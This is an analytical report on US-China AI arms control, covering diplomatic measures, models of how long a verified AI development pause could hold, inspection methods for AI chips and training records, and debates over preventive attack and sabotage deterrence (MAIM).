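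UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. In November 2026 he was still calling the weapons politically unacceptable and demanding a ban, according to *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

By November 2023, 46 countries had joined a US-led political declaration that lists ten measures for responsible military use of AI. China, Russia and North Korea had not joined, according to KBS World's *Hàn Quốc tham gia tuyên bố của 46 nước*.

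A separate series of summits, REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), has lost support from the largest powers. In The Hague in 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a general call to action. In Seoul the next year, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed blueprint, including the United States but not China. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries moved ahead.

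### Which model the record fits

The United States and China have so far agreed on a rule about nuclear decisions, a looser principle about human control, and ways to talk. They have not agreed on a ratio of forces, a cap on computing power, or a level of capability at which both would stop. The measures they have chosen need hardly any inspection, as we would expect from Coe and Vaynman's argument.

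This record fits a contest for relative power fairly well, because both governments accept rules that do not change their relative standing. Some Chinese experts also describe the rivalry as such a contest. Li writes in *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓* that the competition is a typical prisoner's dilemma but will not end with the winner taking all. Li directs the technology and cybersecurity institute at a Chinese state think tank, so the article is better evidence of what Beijing wants foreigners to hear than of its military plans.

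But two states in a race might sign the same documents, since each would accept only limits that did not slow it down. The record is stronger evidence against a narrower claim, that both governments believe a decisive and dangerous goal is close. If they did, they would have a strong reason to negotiate a stop, and there is no public sign that they have tried. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, offers a simpler explanation in VOA's report. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. This explanation would hold in either a race or a contest.

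### A first step or a side issue

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the September measures as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other, rather than as arms control. She argues that they would not restrain AI development in either country or change the balance between the two, and that they include no means of enforcement or verification. The understanding reached in Shenzhen two weeks after her article has the same gaps.

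An incident channel would count as arms control under Schelling and Halperin's broader definition, because it is military cooperation that makes war less likely. Lonergan's narrower use of the term is more helpful here, because it separates talking about a competition from restricting it.

Supporters of the measures see them as a first step. Li calls the dialogue only a beginning and hopes the two countries will go on to draw red lines around dangerous behaviour. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* counts institution-building among the most important results of the May summit. There is a Cold War precedent. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and by 1972 they had agreed on rules for encounters between warships and limits on missile launchers.

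The measures could also help make a later agreement possible. A government cannot report AI accidents to a rival until it requires its own companies to report them, and officials who have compared testing methods will find it easier to define a limit. If the dialogue convinced both governments that advanced AI was more dangerous than they had thought, it could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma.

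The Cold War precedent supports the sceptics too. The superpowers kept adding warheads for two decades after they installed the hotline, and the missile limits of 1972 depended more on satellites and a rough balance of forces than on better communication. A channel also helps only if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

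American officials have said they do not intend the measures to affect the competition. Bessent told CNBC that the Shenzhen understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The two leaders' positions also differ, as a 2026 Euronews headline shows: *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*.

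Both sides of this argument can be right, because the incident channel could prevent a war over a misunderstood accident even if both countries kept arming as fast as before. The claim that it will lead to limits is much more speculative, and the fate of the Geneva talks is a reason to doubt it. That claim would be more credible if the two governments defined a "major military operation" strictly enough that at least one of them had to change a weapon it already has or plans to build.

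## Verification: how early cheating must be found

A pause in AI development or a cap on forces would need far more verification than the measures Washington and Beijing have agreed on, and finding a violation would not be enough. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, American officials assessing verification for START, the treaty that later cut long-range nuclear weapons, separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time.

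Detection and response together must take less time than the cheater needs to break out. Suppose a breakout takes ten months. If inspectors find it after six months and the other government needs three to respond, the response is complete a month before the breakout. If the response takes five months, it comes a month too late, despite four months of warning.

### How long cheating can go unanswered

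In the repeated contest over a prize of 100, a state is left with 45 per round if both keep the agreement to spend 5, about 60.3 while it cheats unanswered, and 25 once the other side responds. If each round counts 0.9 as much as the one before, cheating for *n* rounds does not pay as long as

0.9ⁿ ≥ (60.3 − 45)/(60.3 − 25) ≈ 0.433

This is true for up to seven rounds. If a round is a year, inspectors have to find the cheating and their government has to respond within seven years. The limit falls to three rounds if each round counts only 0.8 times as much as the one before. It is four if the cheat keeps an extra 10 per round after the other side responds, for example because it has seized territory. It is two if every unanswered round also brings a 10 per cent chance of permanent victory.

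In a race to a goal, the threat of later retaliation cannot deter a cheater who would reach the goal first, so verification has to detect cheating before the cheater gets there.

### Why a halted leader keeps its lead for a year

*Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 paper by the economist Li Gan, estimates how early cheating must be found and how that changes during a pause. In its model, a leading country and a follower six months behind compete over the stretch between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader covers this stretch in 18 months. Each country's compute doubles every six months.

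The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed share of the gap each month. If the gap is 100 units, a follower that stays six months behind covers 100 units in six months, or 16.7 a month. In the simplest version of the model, about 13.3 of these come from diffusion and 3.4 from the follower's own research. If the leader halts, the follower has less to copy as the gap shrinks. At 50 units, diffusion adds only 6.6 a month, and near the end almost all progress comes from the follower's own 3.4. Closing the whole gap takes about 12 months, twice the original lead.

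The catch-up time in months is ln(1 + *u*)/*f*, where *f* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader halts. Here *f* is about 13 per cent and *u* is about 3.9.

The 12-month figure is an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated how much copying would make them consistent. In the full version of the calculation, where research speeds up as AI improves, copying has to supply 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start. Nobody has measured this share for China. If Chinese companies depend less on copying, the American lead would run out sooner after a halt.

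### Pausing alone

On these assumptions, the leader could stop for up to 12 months without any agreement and still be ahead. Gan estimates that spending such a pause on safety research would cut the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent. This assumes that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other, perhaps by defending everyone against it. If the follower finishes its programme anyway, the chance falls only from 99 to 94 per cent. These figures come from a scenario in which full-speed development is extremely dangerous, and are not estimates of the actual risk.

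A leader could also slow down instead of stopping. In the model, it never loses first place if it keeps at least 0.86 per cent of its compute on capability research, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. But its lead shrinks, which leaves it less time to respond. Slowing down can even make the world less safe. One rule in the model caps the monthly risk from the leader's own AI. Without a rival, this lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent. With a racing follower, the same rule raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent, because the leader slows down most at the dangerous final stage, where the follower catches up.

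Better security gives the leader more time. Halving diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, while cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5.

### What it takes to deter a secret advance

A mutual pause can last longer than 12 months because neither side gains on the other, provided that both keep to it. In Gan's example, each government has four possible payoffs:

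| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **State advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

*C* is the payoff for cooperating (2.5), *T* for a successful breakout (3.2), *R* for an open race (1.0) and *S* for waiting while the rival advances (0.6). These payoffs assume that survival is worth 1 and strategic control another 4, which the two states share equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. Cooperation is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5.

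This is a prisoner's dilemma, so an unmonitored pause fails. Let *m* be the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average number of findings inspectors would make per month while a rival was cheating, and let *w* be the response window in months. The chance of catching the rival within that window is 1 − e^(−*mw*). A government that catches its rival in time restarts its own programme, because it values an open race at 1.0 and waiting at only 0.6. The cheating government then gets *R* instead of *T*.

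A government keeps the agreement if its expected payoff from cheating is no higher than *C*. This sets the least monitoring that deters. The most that the two governments will pay for comes from comparing the agreement with an open race. If each unit of monitoring costs a government *η* (eta), it will not spend more than the *C* − *R* that it gains by cooperating. Together, these conditions are

ξ/*w* ≤ *m* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/*η*

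where ξ (xi) is the temptation to cheat, ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)]. In the example, ξ is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, and *η* is 27. The most monitoring that both governments will accept is 1.5/27, about 0.056 findings a month. The least that deters is 0.383 divided by the window. The two are equal when the window is 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window, because with any less time, deterring a breakout costs more than the agreement is worth.

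The required rate of detection is surprisingly low. With a window of 12 months, 0.032 findings a month are enough, which gives a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time and means that 68 per cent of attempts would succeed. About half would still succeed under the most intensive monitoring either government would accept. Holding the success rate to 10 per cent would take about three and a half times that much monitoring.

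This is enough if both governments calculate as the model assumes, since neither then tries to cheat. But neither condition includes *S*, the payoff to a government whose rival cheats. Suppose a government suspects that its rival might cheat whatever the incentives. With the least monitoring that deters cheating at the start of the pause, the government should sign if it thinks the chance of this is below about 36 per cent. If *S* were −10 instead of 0.6, as it might be in a race to a goal, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent. A government that feared losing its independence would therefore want much more monitoring than the model requires.

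### Why the window shrinks during an honest pause

During the pause, both countries stop capability research but keep adding chips for their customers and for safety research. The gap between their best models stays the same. But if the country that is behind starts cheating in the second year, it has far more compute than it had on the first day, so it closes the gap faster than if it had started then.

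| Month of the pause | Response window, months | Monitoring needed, findings per month | Value of the agreement after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

An open race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both governments would rather race than pay for the monitoring. Support for the agreement ends at month 18.9, when the window reaches 6.89 months, even though nobody has cheated and the leader's lead has not changed.

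An inspection standard that is strict enough at the start of a pause can therefore fail later. Suppose the parties agree that inspectors must find any breakout within a year, and the follower starts one in month 12 of a two-year pause. Inspectors who find it ten months later have met the standard, but the follower had already caught up 8.61 months after starting.

In these equations, the window shrinks only because compute grows. If the two governments also froze the number of chips, the catch-up time would stay the same throughout the pause. Gan does not examine such a freeze, but finds that compute growth is one of the two inputs that matter most. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, support would end at month 10.9. A freeze would be expensive because civilian AI uses the same chips. Even with a freeze, better algorithms could shorten the window.

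### What changes the date

Changing one input at a time gives very different dates in Gan's model:

| Change to the example | Support ends |
|---|---|
| No change | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins |
| Restarting takes one month | Month 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | Month 25.5 |
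| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never begins |
| Equal rivals, and a 12-month lead is decisive | Month 12.4 |

In the example of a 36-month pause, the model covers the period up to month 31.8. A breakout that began later could not succeed before the pause ended on schedule.

Near-equal rivals have less time to respond to each other. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader depends on its own research instead of copying, and would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither government would pay for at the original price. At half that price, an agreement becomes possible. If the rivals are also equal in capability, one that cheats moves ahead on the first day, so an agreement can work only if a small lead is harmless. If a six-month lead is decisive, the agreement never begins.

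China probably falls between the two cases. The follower in the main example does as much research of its own as it could with 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. Colin Kahl estimates that Chinese companies have about a seventh as much AI computing power as American ones. If they used the same share of it for research and were six months behind, support for the agreement would end between months 2.5 and 8, at the original monitoring cost. This is a rough reading of a stylised model, but it suggests that 18.9 months may be too optimistic for the United States and China.

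Matched safety research makes cooperation more valuable. If the agreement commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, the simulated chance of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause falls by about a third. Gan applies the same cut to the 10 per cent risk in the payoffs, which raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and monitoring easier to justify, and the critical window falls to 5.44 months. Inspectors would have to check the safety research too, but the agreement would still last longer unless this raised the cost of monitoring by more than 27 per cent.

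Greater danger makes an agreement more valuable but can also make it harder to enforce. In another variant of the model, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. This variant raises the chance of catastrophe in an open race from the 40 per cent assumed in the payoffs to the 80 per cent used in the scenario behind the rest of the model. At that risk, a leader that caught the follower cheating early in the pause would rather keep waiting than join the race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. By month 6.1, safety research has made racing safe enough for the leader's threat to race to be credible. If full-speed development carries only a 25 per cent risk, the threat is credible from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that support ends almost at once.

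### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration rather than measuring them, so the dates are not forecasts of how long a real agreement would last. The result that the window shrinks is much firmer, because it needs only a fixed gap and growing compute. The model also leaves out false alarms, which would make cooperation harder, and repeated renewal of the agreement, which could make it easier.

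The cost of monitoring includes money and effort, but not the security risk of inspections that Coe and Vaynman describe. In the example, monitoring costs 27 per unit, and no agreement can begin if it costs more than 47. If each government valued the secrets it would reveal at three-quarters of the cost of the inspections, the total would be just over 47 and the agreement could not begin.

The dates also depend on what counts as a decisive breakout. Gan treats the leader as having lost its position once the follower's systems surpass the leader's frozen ones. But if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months, the follower gains only a temporary lead. The leader still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6, because its research is more than seven times as fast.

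The main example therefore describes a contest for relative power in which a state can use a temporary lead to win something lasting. In a strict race to the final milestone, the follower's breakout would not be decisive, and monitors would need to watch the leader instead. Under the same equations, the agreement could then hold until about month 23. The choice of model affects who is tempted to cheat more than it affects how long the agreement could hold.

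### What inspectors could check today

Counting chips in a known data centre needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that inspectors visit each site, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. In a close precedent, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) recount in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*.

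Undeclared chips are a harder problem, because a government could cheat by spreading its training over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors might have to watch sites with as few as 5,000 chips. They would rather follow chips from the factory than search for secret buildings, because only a few companies can make advanced chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would move nearly all AI chips into monitored sites. Its drafters expect this to be easy to verify for large data centres, which intelligence agencies probably already know about. For small ones, the treaty would rely more on each country's own authorities.

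Knowing where the chips are does not show what they are used for. Power use gives some indication, but a state could disguise it. The most promising methods check a country's training records without revealing them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work. Equipment in the data centre makes a short digital fingerprint of all the code and data that pass through it. The fingerprint does not reveal their contents, but it lets the state prove later that it has not altered its records. The state then supplies the records to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard. There, software that both sides have inspected checks the records against the fingerprint, tests whether the work followed the rules, and shows the rival only the result.

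Inspectors can also rerun samples of the declared work and add up the chip time. If the records account for 99 per cent of what 100,000 chips did in a month, the unexplained 1 per cent is equivalent to 1,000 chips running full time for that month. Whether that is enough for a breakout depends on how efficient algorithms have become, so the acceptable unexplained share would shrink over the years.

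Parts of this system exist. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have run a test in which the parties inspected one another's code and ran it on private data that none of them revealed. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks confidential computing, the technology behind the test, is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not trust it to withstand the United States or China. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) gives a similar warning about today's chips and adds that AI capabilities are improving faster than the ability to test them. Inspectors might therefore confirm that they have the right model without knowing how dangerous it is.

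Checks that rely on people could start sooner than those that rely on hardware. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely separate ways to check large-scale AI work. Three use hardware, and the others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but cannot say how well the programmes would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. They expect states to be able to get around the hardware methods until research advances substantially.

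### Software that changes after the inspection

Limits on AI in weapons are much harder to verify than Cold War limits on missiles, which inspectors could check by physical measurement. The Soviet SS-20 missile, which a treaty banned, looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, but a detector could tell them apart by the neutrons from their warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that no comparable test exists for AI. Researchers are trying to read a model's intentions from its inner workings, but most experts would not yet accept their results as conclusive.

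Suppose two countries agree that a person must approve every shot. An inspector could examine a drone's wiring to confirm that its AI cannot fire the weapon. Harack and colleagues point out that the inspector would also learn a lot about the drone that is unrelated to the agreement, and that the owner could still cheat in two ways. The owner could change the hardware after the inspection, though a later inspection, a whistleblower or captured wreckage might reveal the change. Or the owner could leave the drone as it was, so that it still passes inspection, and have an automated system elsewhere send the signal to fire without a person's approval. This second method requires a radio link that the enemy can jam, so the rule would still limit the drone somewhat.

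Another option is to show that the drone's computer is too weak to run the drone without a person. This would be easier to check, but the limit on computing power would have to fall as software became more efficient.

This kind of cheating is hard to detect in time because it can be done so quickly. A government could prepare the forbidden software in secret and install it on thousands of drones on the eve of a war, and no inspection schedule could leave other states time to respond. But such cheating would seldom decide the whole competition, and in a contest for relative power a state can tolerate some undetected cheating, unless surprise in the first days of a war would let the cheater seize territory.

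### How far off the missing tools are

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that nobody could yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but that states probably could after five years of serious effort. They rated the prospects for verifying rules on AI weapons as "very limited" at the time and "limited" after five years. Monitoring devices that sit beside existing chips might take only months to design and install. Security features inside the chips would take several years, because companies would have to design new chips and then replace much of the existing stock.

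The estimates had hardly changed a year later. In April 2026, Harack still thought a robust system needed a few years of work. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification equipment, describes a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, is running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes its findings. Amodo has an interest in making the field look promising, so its modest account of progress is fairly credible.

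Several years is far longer than a response window of 6 to 12 months. If two governments started building the equipment only after a pause began, even a two-year project would finish after support for the agreement had ended, which happens at month 18.9 in Gan's main example. Until the equipment was ready, they would have to depend on chip counts, whistleblowers and spies. These might be enough at first, since deterrence in the example needs only a 32 per cent chance of finding a breakout within a year. But none of the readiness studies estimates how often such methods would find one, so it is unclear whether they meet even this low standard.

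### What must come before an agreement

The most urgent preparation is a record of who has which chips. If a government starts counting only when a pause begins, it cannot be sure how many chips its rival has already hidden. The United States needs such a record anyway, to know whether buyers are breaking its export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and what for. China would probably not accept American export checks as neutral verification, but each country could use the same methods to check the other.

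Governments also need monitoring devices and a neutral data centre that experts from both sides have tried to break. In Gan's model, cheaper monitoring extends an agreement more than almost anything else, so this research would be useful even if it only made existing methods cheaper. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that later inspections reveal less. A government can do this without waiting for its rival, and separating the two becomes more expensive with every data centre built near such equipment.

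Inspectors could start before their equipment is complete. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an initial system with known gaps, along with the legal powers to close them quickly once governments want to. Inspectors who already had access to a few commercial data centres could extend their work to others much faster than a new organisation could.

The governments should also decide beforehand what counts as a breakout, who judges the evidence and how each would restart its programme in response. In the main example, every month that a government needs to restart brings the end of the agreement forward by about four months. They also need either a detection deadline that tightens as compute grows or a limit on new chips that keeps the time available for detection from shrinking.

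None of these preparations would let inspectors find a last-minute change to a weapon's AI software in time. Governments can still agree on limits for these weapons, but they should choose ones that would leave each side reasonably safe if the other broke them on the first day of a war.

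## Deterrence and preventive attack: when threats must work

A government that cannot verify its rival's restraint may still try to stop a dangerous advance by threatening to sabotage the work or punish the rival. If it expects the threat to fail, it may launch a *preventive attack*, striking now because it expects the rival to be stronger later.

### Why a declining state may fight now

James Fearon explained the logic of preventive attack in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell generalised it in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). War is destructive, so both sides would usually prefer some settlement to fighting. A rising state can offer one, but once it is stronger it will have no reason to honour the offer, and no court can make it do so. Fearon and Powell call this a *commitment problem*.

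In a simplified version, two states are in dispute over something worth *V*. The declining state would win a war today with probability *p*, and after the shift in power with the lower probability *q*. War would cost it *c*. If it waits, the two states later divide *V* in proportion to their strength, without fighting. Before the shift, the rising state can also make a concession worth up to *b* that it cannot take back. The declining state fights now if

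(*p* − *q*)*V* > *b* + *c*

Suppose *V* is 100, *p* is 0.5, *q* is 0.1, *b* is 10 and each side loses 20 by going to war. Fighting now is worth 30 to the declining state (50 − 20), and waiting is worth 20 (10 + 10), so it fights. The rising state also gets 30 from the war. Both would do better if the rising state promised to leave its rival 35 after the shift and keep 65 for itself. But by then it would have a 90% chance of winning a war, so the declining state has no reason to believe the promise. Better information would not prevent this war, because neither side has misjudged anything.

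### Sudden and gradual shifts

In a race to a goal, most of the shift in power happens at once, when somebody reaches the goal. In a contest for relative power, a shift of the same size might take eight years, with the declining state's chance of winning a war falling by 5 percentage points a year. The declining state then loses only 5 by waiting a year, because it can still fight the year after. The rising state can keep the peace by conceding 5 a year for four years. By then fighting is worth only 10 to the declining state, no more than it would get from the final settlement, so the rising state doesn't have to concede anything further.

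The concessions add up to 20 in both cases. The rising state can make them when the shift is gradual because it never has to hand over more than 5 at once. A sudden shift requires all 20 before the date, and the rising state can offer only 10. In an AI competition, a concession could also reduce the shift itself, for example if the leader sold chips to its rival or gave it access to its models.

A contest can still produce sudden shifts in a single region. If China expected that within a year Taiwan would receive a drone defence that would make an invasion hopeless, China would face the same choice on a smaller scale.

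In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so fear of a disarming strike could cause a preventive attack even if such a strike were impossible. Kreps sees the long, ambiguous period before AGI as the main danger, and suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer because everyone would know their relative position. That would reduce wars caused by misjudgment. But a faster race also makes power shift in a shorter time, and the worked example ends in war even though both states are fully informed.

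Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider such a war unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. This fits the condition above, since a state that already had AGI would lose a large advantage when its rival caught up, and could probably fight with smaller losses before then. The United States was in a similar position when it alone had atomic bombs, but it did not attack the Soviet Union.

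Nuclear weapons make open preventive war much less attractive. If war with a nuclear power meant losses of 500 instead of 20, the declining state in the example would not fight even if waiting left it with nothing. A government in that position would look for an attack with much smaller losses than war, such as sabotaging the rival's AI project.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Katzke and Futerman treat such sabotage as one of the dangers of racing. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose using it as a deterrent, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that bid for AI dominance would have to expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded. The rivals could start with covert interference, then escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

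The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could retaliate. MAIM relies instead on stopping a project. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme and presents it as a way to gain some years in which states could set up a more verifiable arrangement.

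For the threat of preventive attack to work, a rival's progress must be visible, and both sides must know roughly what would provoke an attack. Sabotage must be able to stop the project in time. The attack must also stay limited, or it could lead to a war worse than the domination it was meant to prevent.

### Seeing a bid for dominance

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that a government could see superintelligence coming as it can see nuclear missiles. A rival could hide the work, and outsiders might misjudge even a system they knew about, much the same problems that make a pause hard to verify. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's designers admit.

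The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) goes further in *Refining MAIM* (2025), whose main arguments Hendrycks and Khoja attribute to David Abecassis. MIRI notes that even developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and that a model can improve a good deal after its main training. It also finds the proposal circular, because Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but without inspections a state may not know when to carry out the threat.

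Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies spy on rival AI projects anyway, and that most laboratories are easy for a well-resourced state to penetrate. This is a fair point, but it depends on weak security that both governments have other reasons to fix. Hendrycks and Khoja add that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is a reason to want a remedy, but it does not help a government that cannot tell whether to attack this month or next year.

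Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research with no people involved. MIRI thinks this is too late, since the step from there to a decisive advantage could be very short. A state could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would justify an attack. According to OpenAI's figures for 2026, for example, its agents completed a growing share of research tasks over several months, and no single increase would have been an obvious reason to bomb a data centre.

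Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts put months or years between a recursion and superintelligence, and that a red line does not have to be precise. American generals have said they might respond to a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said exactly how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has shut down the American power grid. The example is only partly convincing, because a nationwide blackout is sudden and obvious, whereas research is automated gradually and out of public view.

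MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Outsiders could see a violation and would have longer to respond. But the rule would delay many civilian benefits of AI. It would also resemble the caps on computing power that supporters of a treaty want, though it would be enforced by sabotage.

### Whether sabotage would stop it

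Sabotage is a form of *deterrence by denial*, which convinces a state that its plan will fail. *Deterrence by punishment* threatens further harm even if the plan succeeds. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to a state and the attempt costs 10. Denial alone deters the state only if sabotage is at least 90 per cent likely to stop the project. If the saboteur also inflicts a further loss of 30 whenever it stops the project, about 69 per cent is enough.

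Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, doubt that the threat of denial would deter a state from continuing its programme. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they point out that a state that halts its programme loses it, just as it would if someone sabotaged it, so it risks little more by carrying on.

MIRI also doubts that sabotage could reach 90 per cent. Developers who notice tampering with a training run can go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In two series of war games about superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects. According to the MIRI essay, this slowed AI development but was never seen to halt it, though the sample was limited.

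Hendrycks and Khoja have a better case on hardware. The largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to put underground easily, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Defending against such measures would leave a developer with less money and time for research. They also argue that MAIM would be useful even against a state that raced anyway, because it would slow the project, and a state that continued despite milder attacks would reveal its intentions.

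A delay can be enough to prevent a sudden shift in power. If the leader is six months ahead, sabotage that delays it by six months removes the lead. Theft also narrows the gap, without destroying anything. But if the goal is still attractive, the saboteur has to keep attacking for years, while the target learns from each attack and rebuilds.

### Keeping a limited attack limited

In 2018 the first Trump administration said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might therefore accept the risk of American domination rather than risk nuclear war. An attack that cut the chance of domination by 50 percentage points but carried a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war would be worthwhile only if the leaders considered nuclear war less than five times as bad as domination. Most governments would probably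 consider it far worse than that.

Governments also regard training AI as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials come to see a bid for superintelligence as a threat to their survival, and they argue that such a bid could count as an act of war. Iran did bomb Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it was already at war with the United States, so the bombing is weak evidence about what governments would do or tolerate in peacetime.

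To limit the danger, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend an escalation ladder, in which a state begins with mild sabotage and becomes more forceful only if the rival continues. Escalating gradually conflicts with the need to act in time. If a recursion took three months and each step needed a month to take effect and let the rival respond, the state could take only three steps. A government that feared a faster recursion would have to start with its most violent option.

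It can also be hard to tell who carried out an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say this does not matter because the attack disables the project whoever is responsible, but blaming the wrong country could still lead to escalation. If Russia secretly sabotaged an American project and Washington blamed China, the limited attack could start a war between the United States and China, even though neither had attacked the other.

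MAIM is therefore more convincing as an account of what frightened governments might do than as a plan for keeping the peace. Its critics show that the deterrent would be unreliable, but not that states would refrain from sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States could also reject MAIM by protecting its projects and threatening massive retaliation. That would preserve its chance of winning and leave China with only the more dangerous ways to stop it.

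### The "suicide region"

The economist David Tan rejects the common hope that a sufficiently terrible risk would restrain both sides without sabotage, as the risk of nuclear war has. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) compares a nuclear first strike with the deployment of AGI.

A first strike succeeds with probability π (pi) and wins a prize worth *V*. If it fails, retaliation causes damage *D*. The strike costs *I* either way, and a state that waits keeps the peace, which counts as 0. Striking is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

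(*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π

With *I* = 10 and *D* = 100, the prize must be worth more than 120 if π is 0.5, and more than 1,000 if π is 0.1. Greater damage or a lower chance of success makes the state more cautious.

In Tan's AGI race, *V* is the prize for deploying first, π is the chance that the system is safe, and *D* is the harm a catastrophe would do to each state. The state that deploys first expects π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and the other expects −(1 − π)*D*. Both payoffs include the same expected harm, so however large *D* is, deploying first is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/π, which is 20 if π is 0.5.

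A state expects to gain from deployment only if the prize exceeds 120. Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the "suicide region". If the prize is 60, a state that deploys expects to lose 30, but it deploys anyway because it expects to lose 50 if its rival deploys instead.

The result depends on the assumption that if the state waits, the rival will deploy an equally unsafe system just as soon. Tan acknowledges this, describing the rival's acceleration as "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". In the nuclear case, he assumes that nothing happens if the state waits. The two results therefore differ because of what the rival is expected to do, not because of anything particular to AI.

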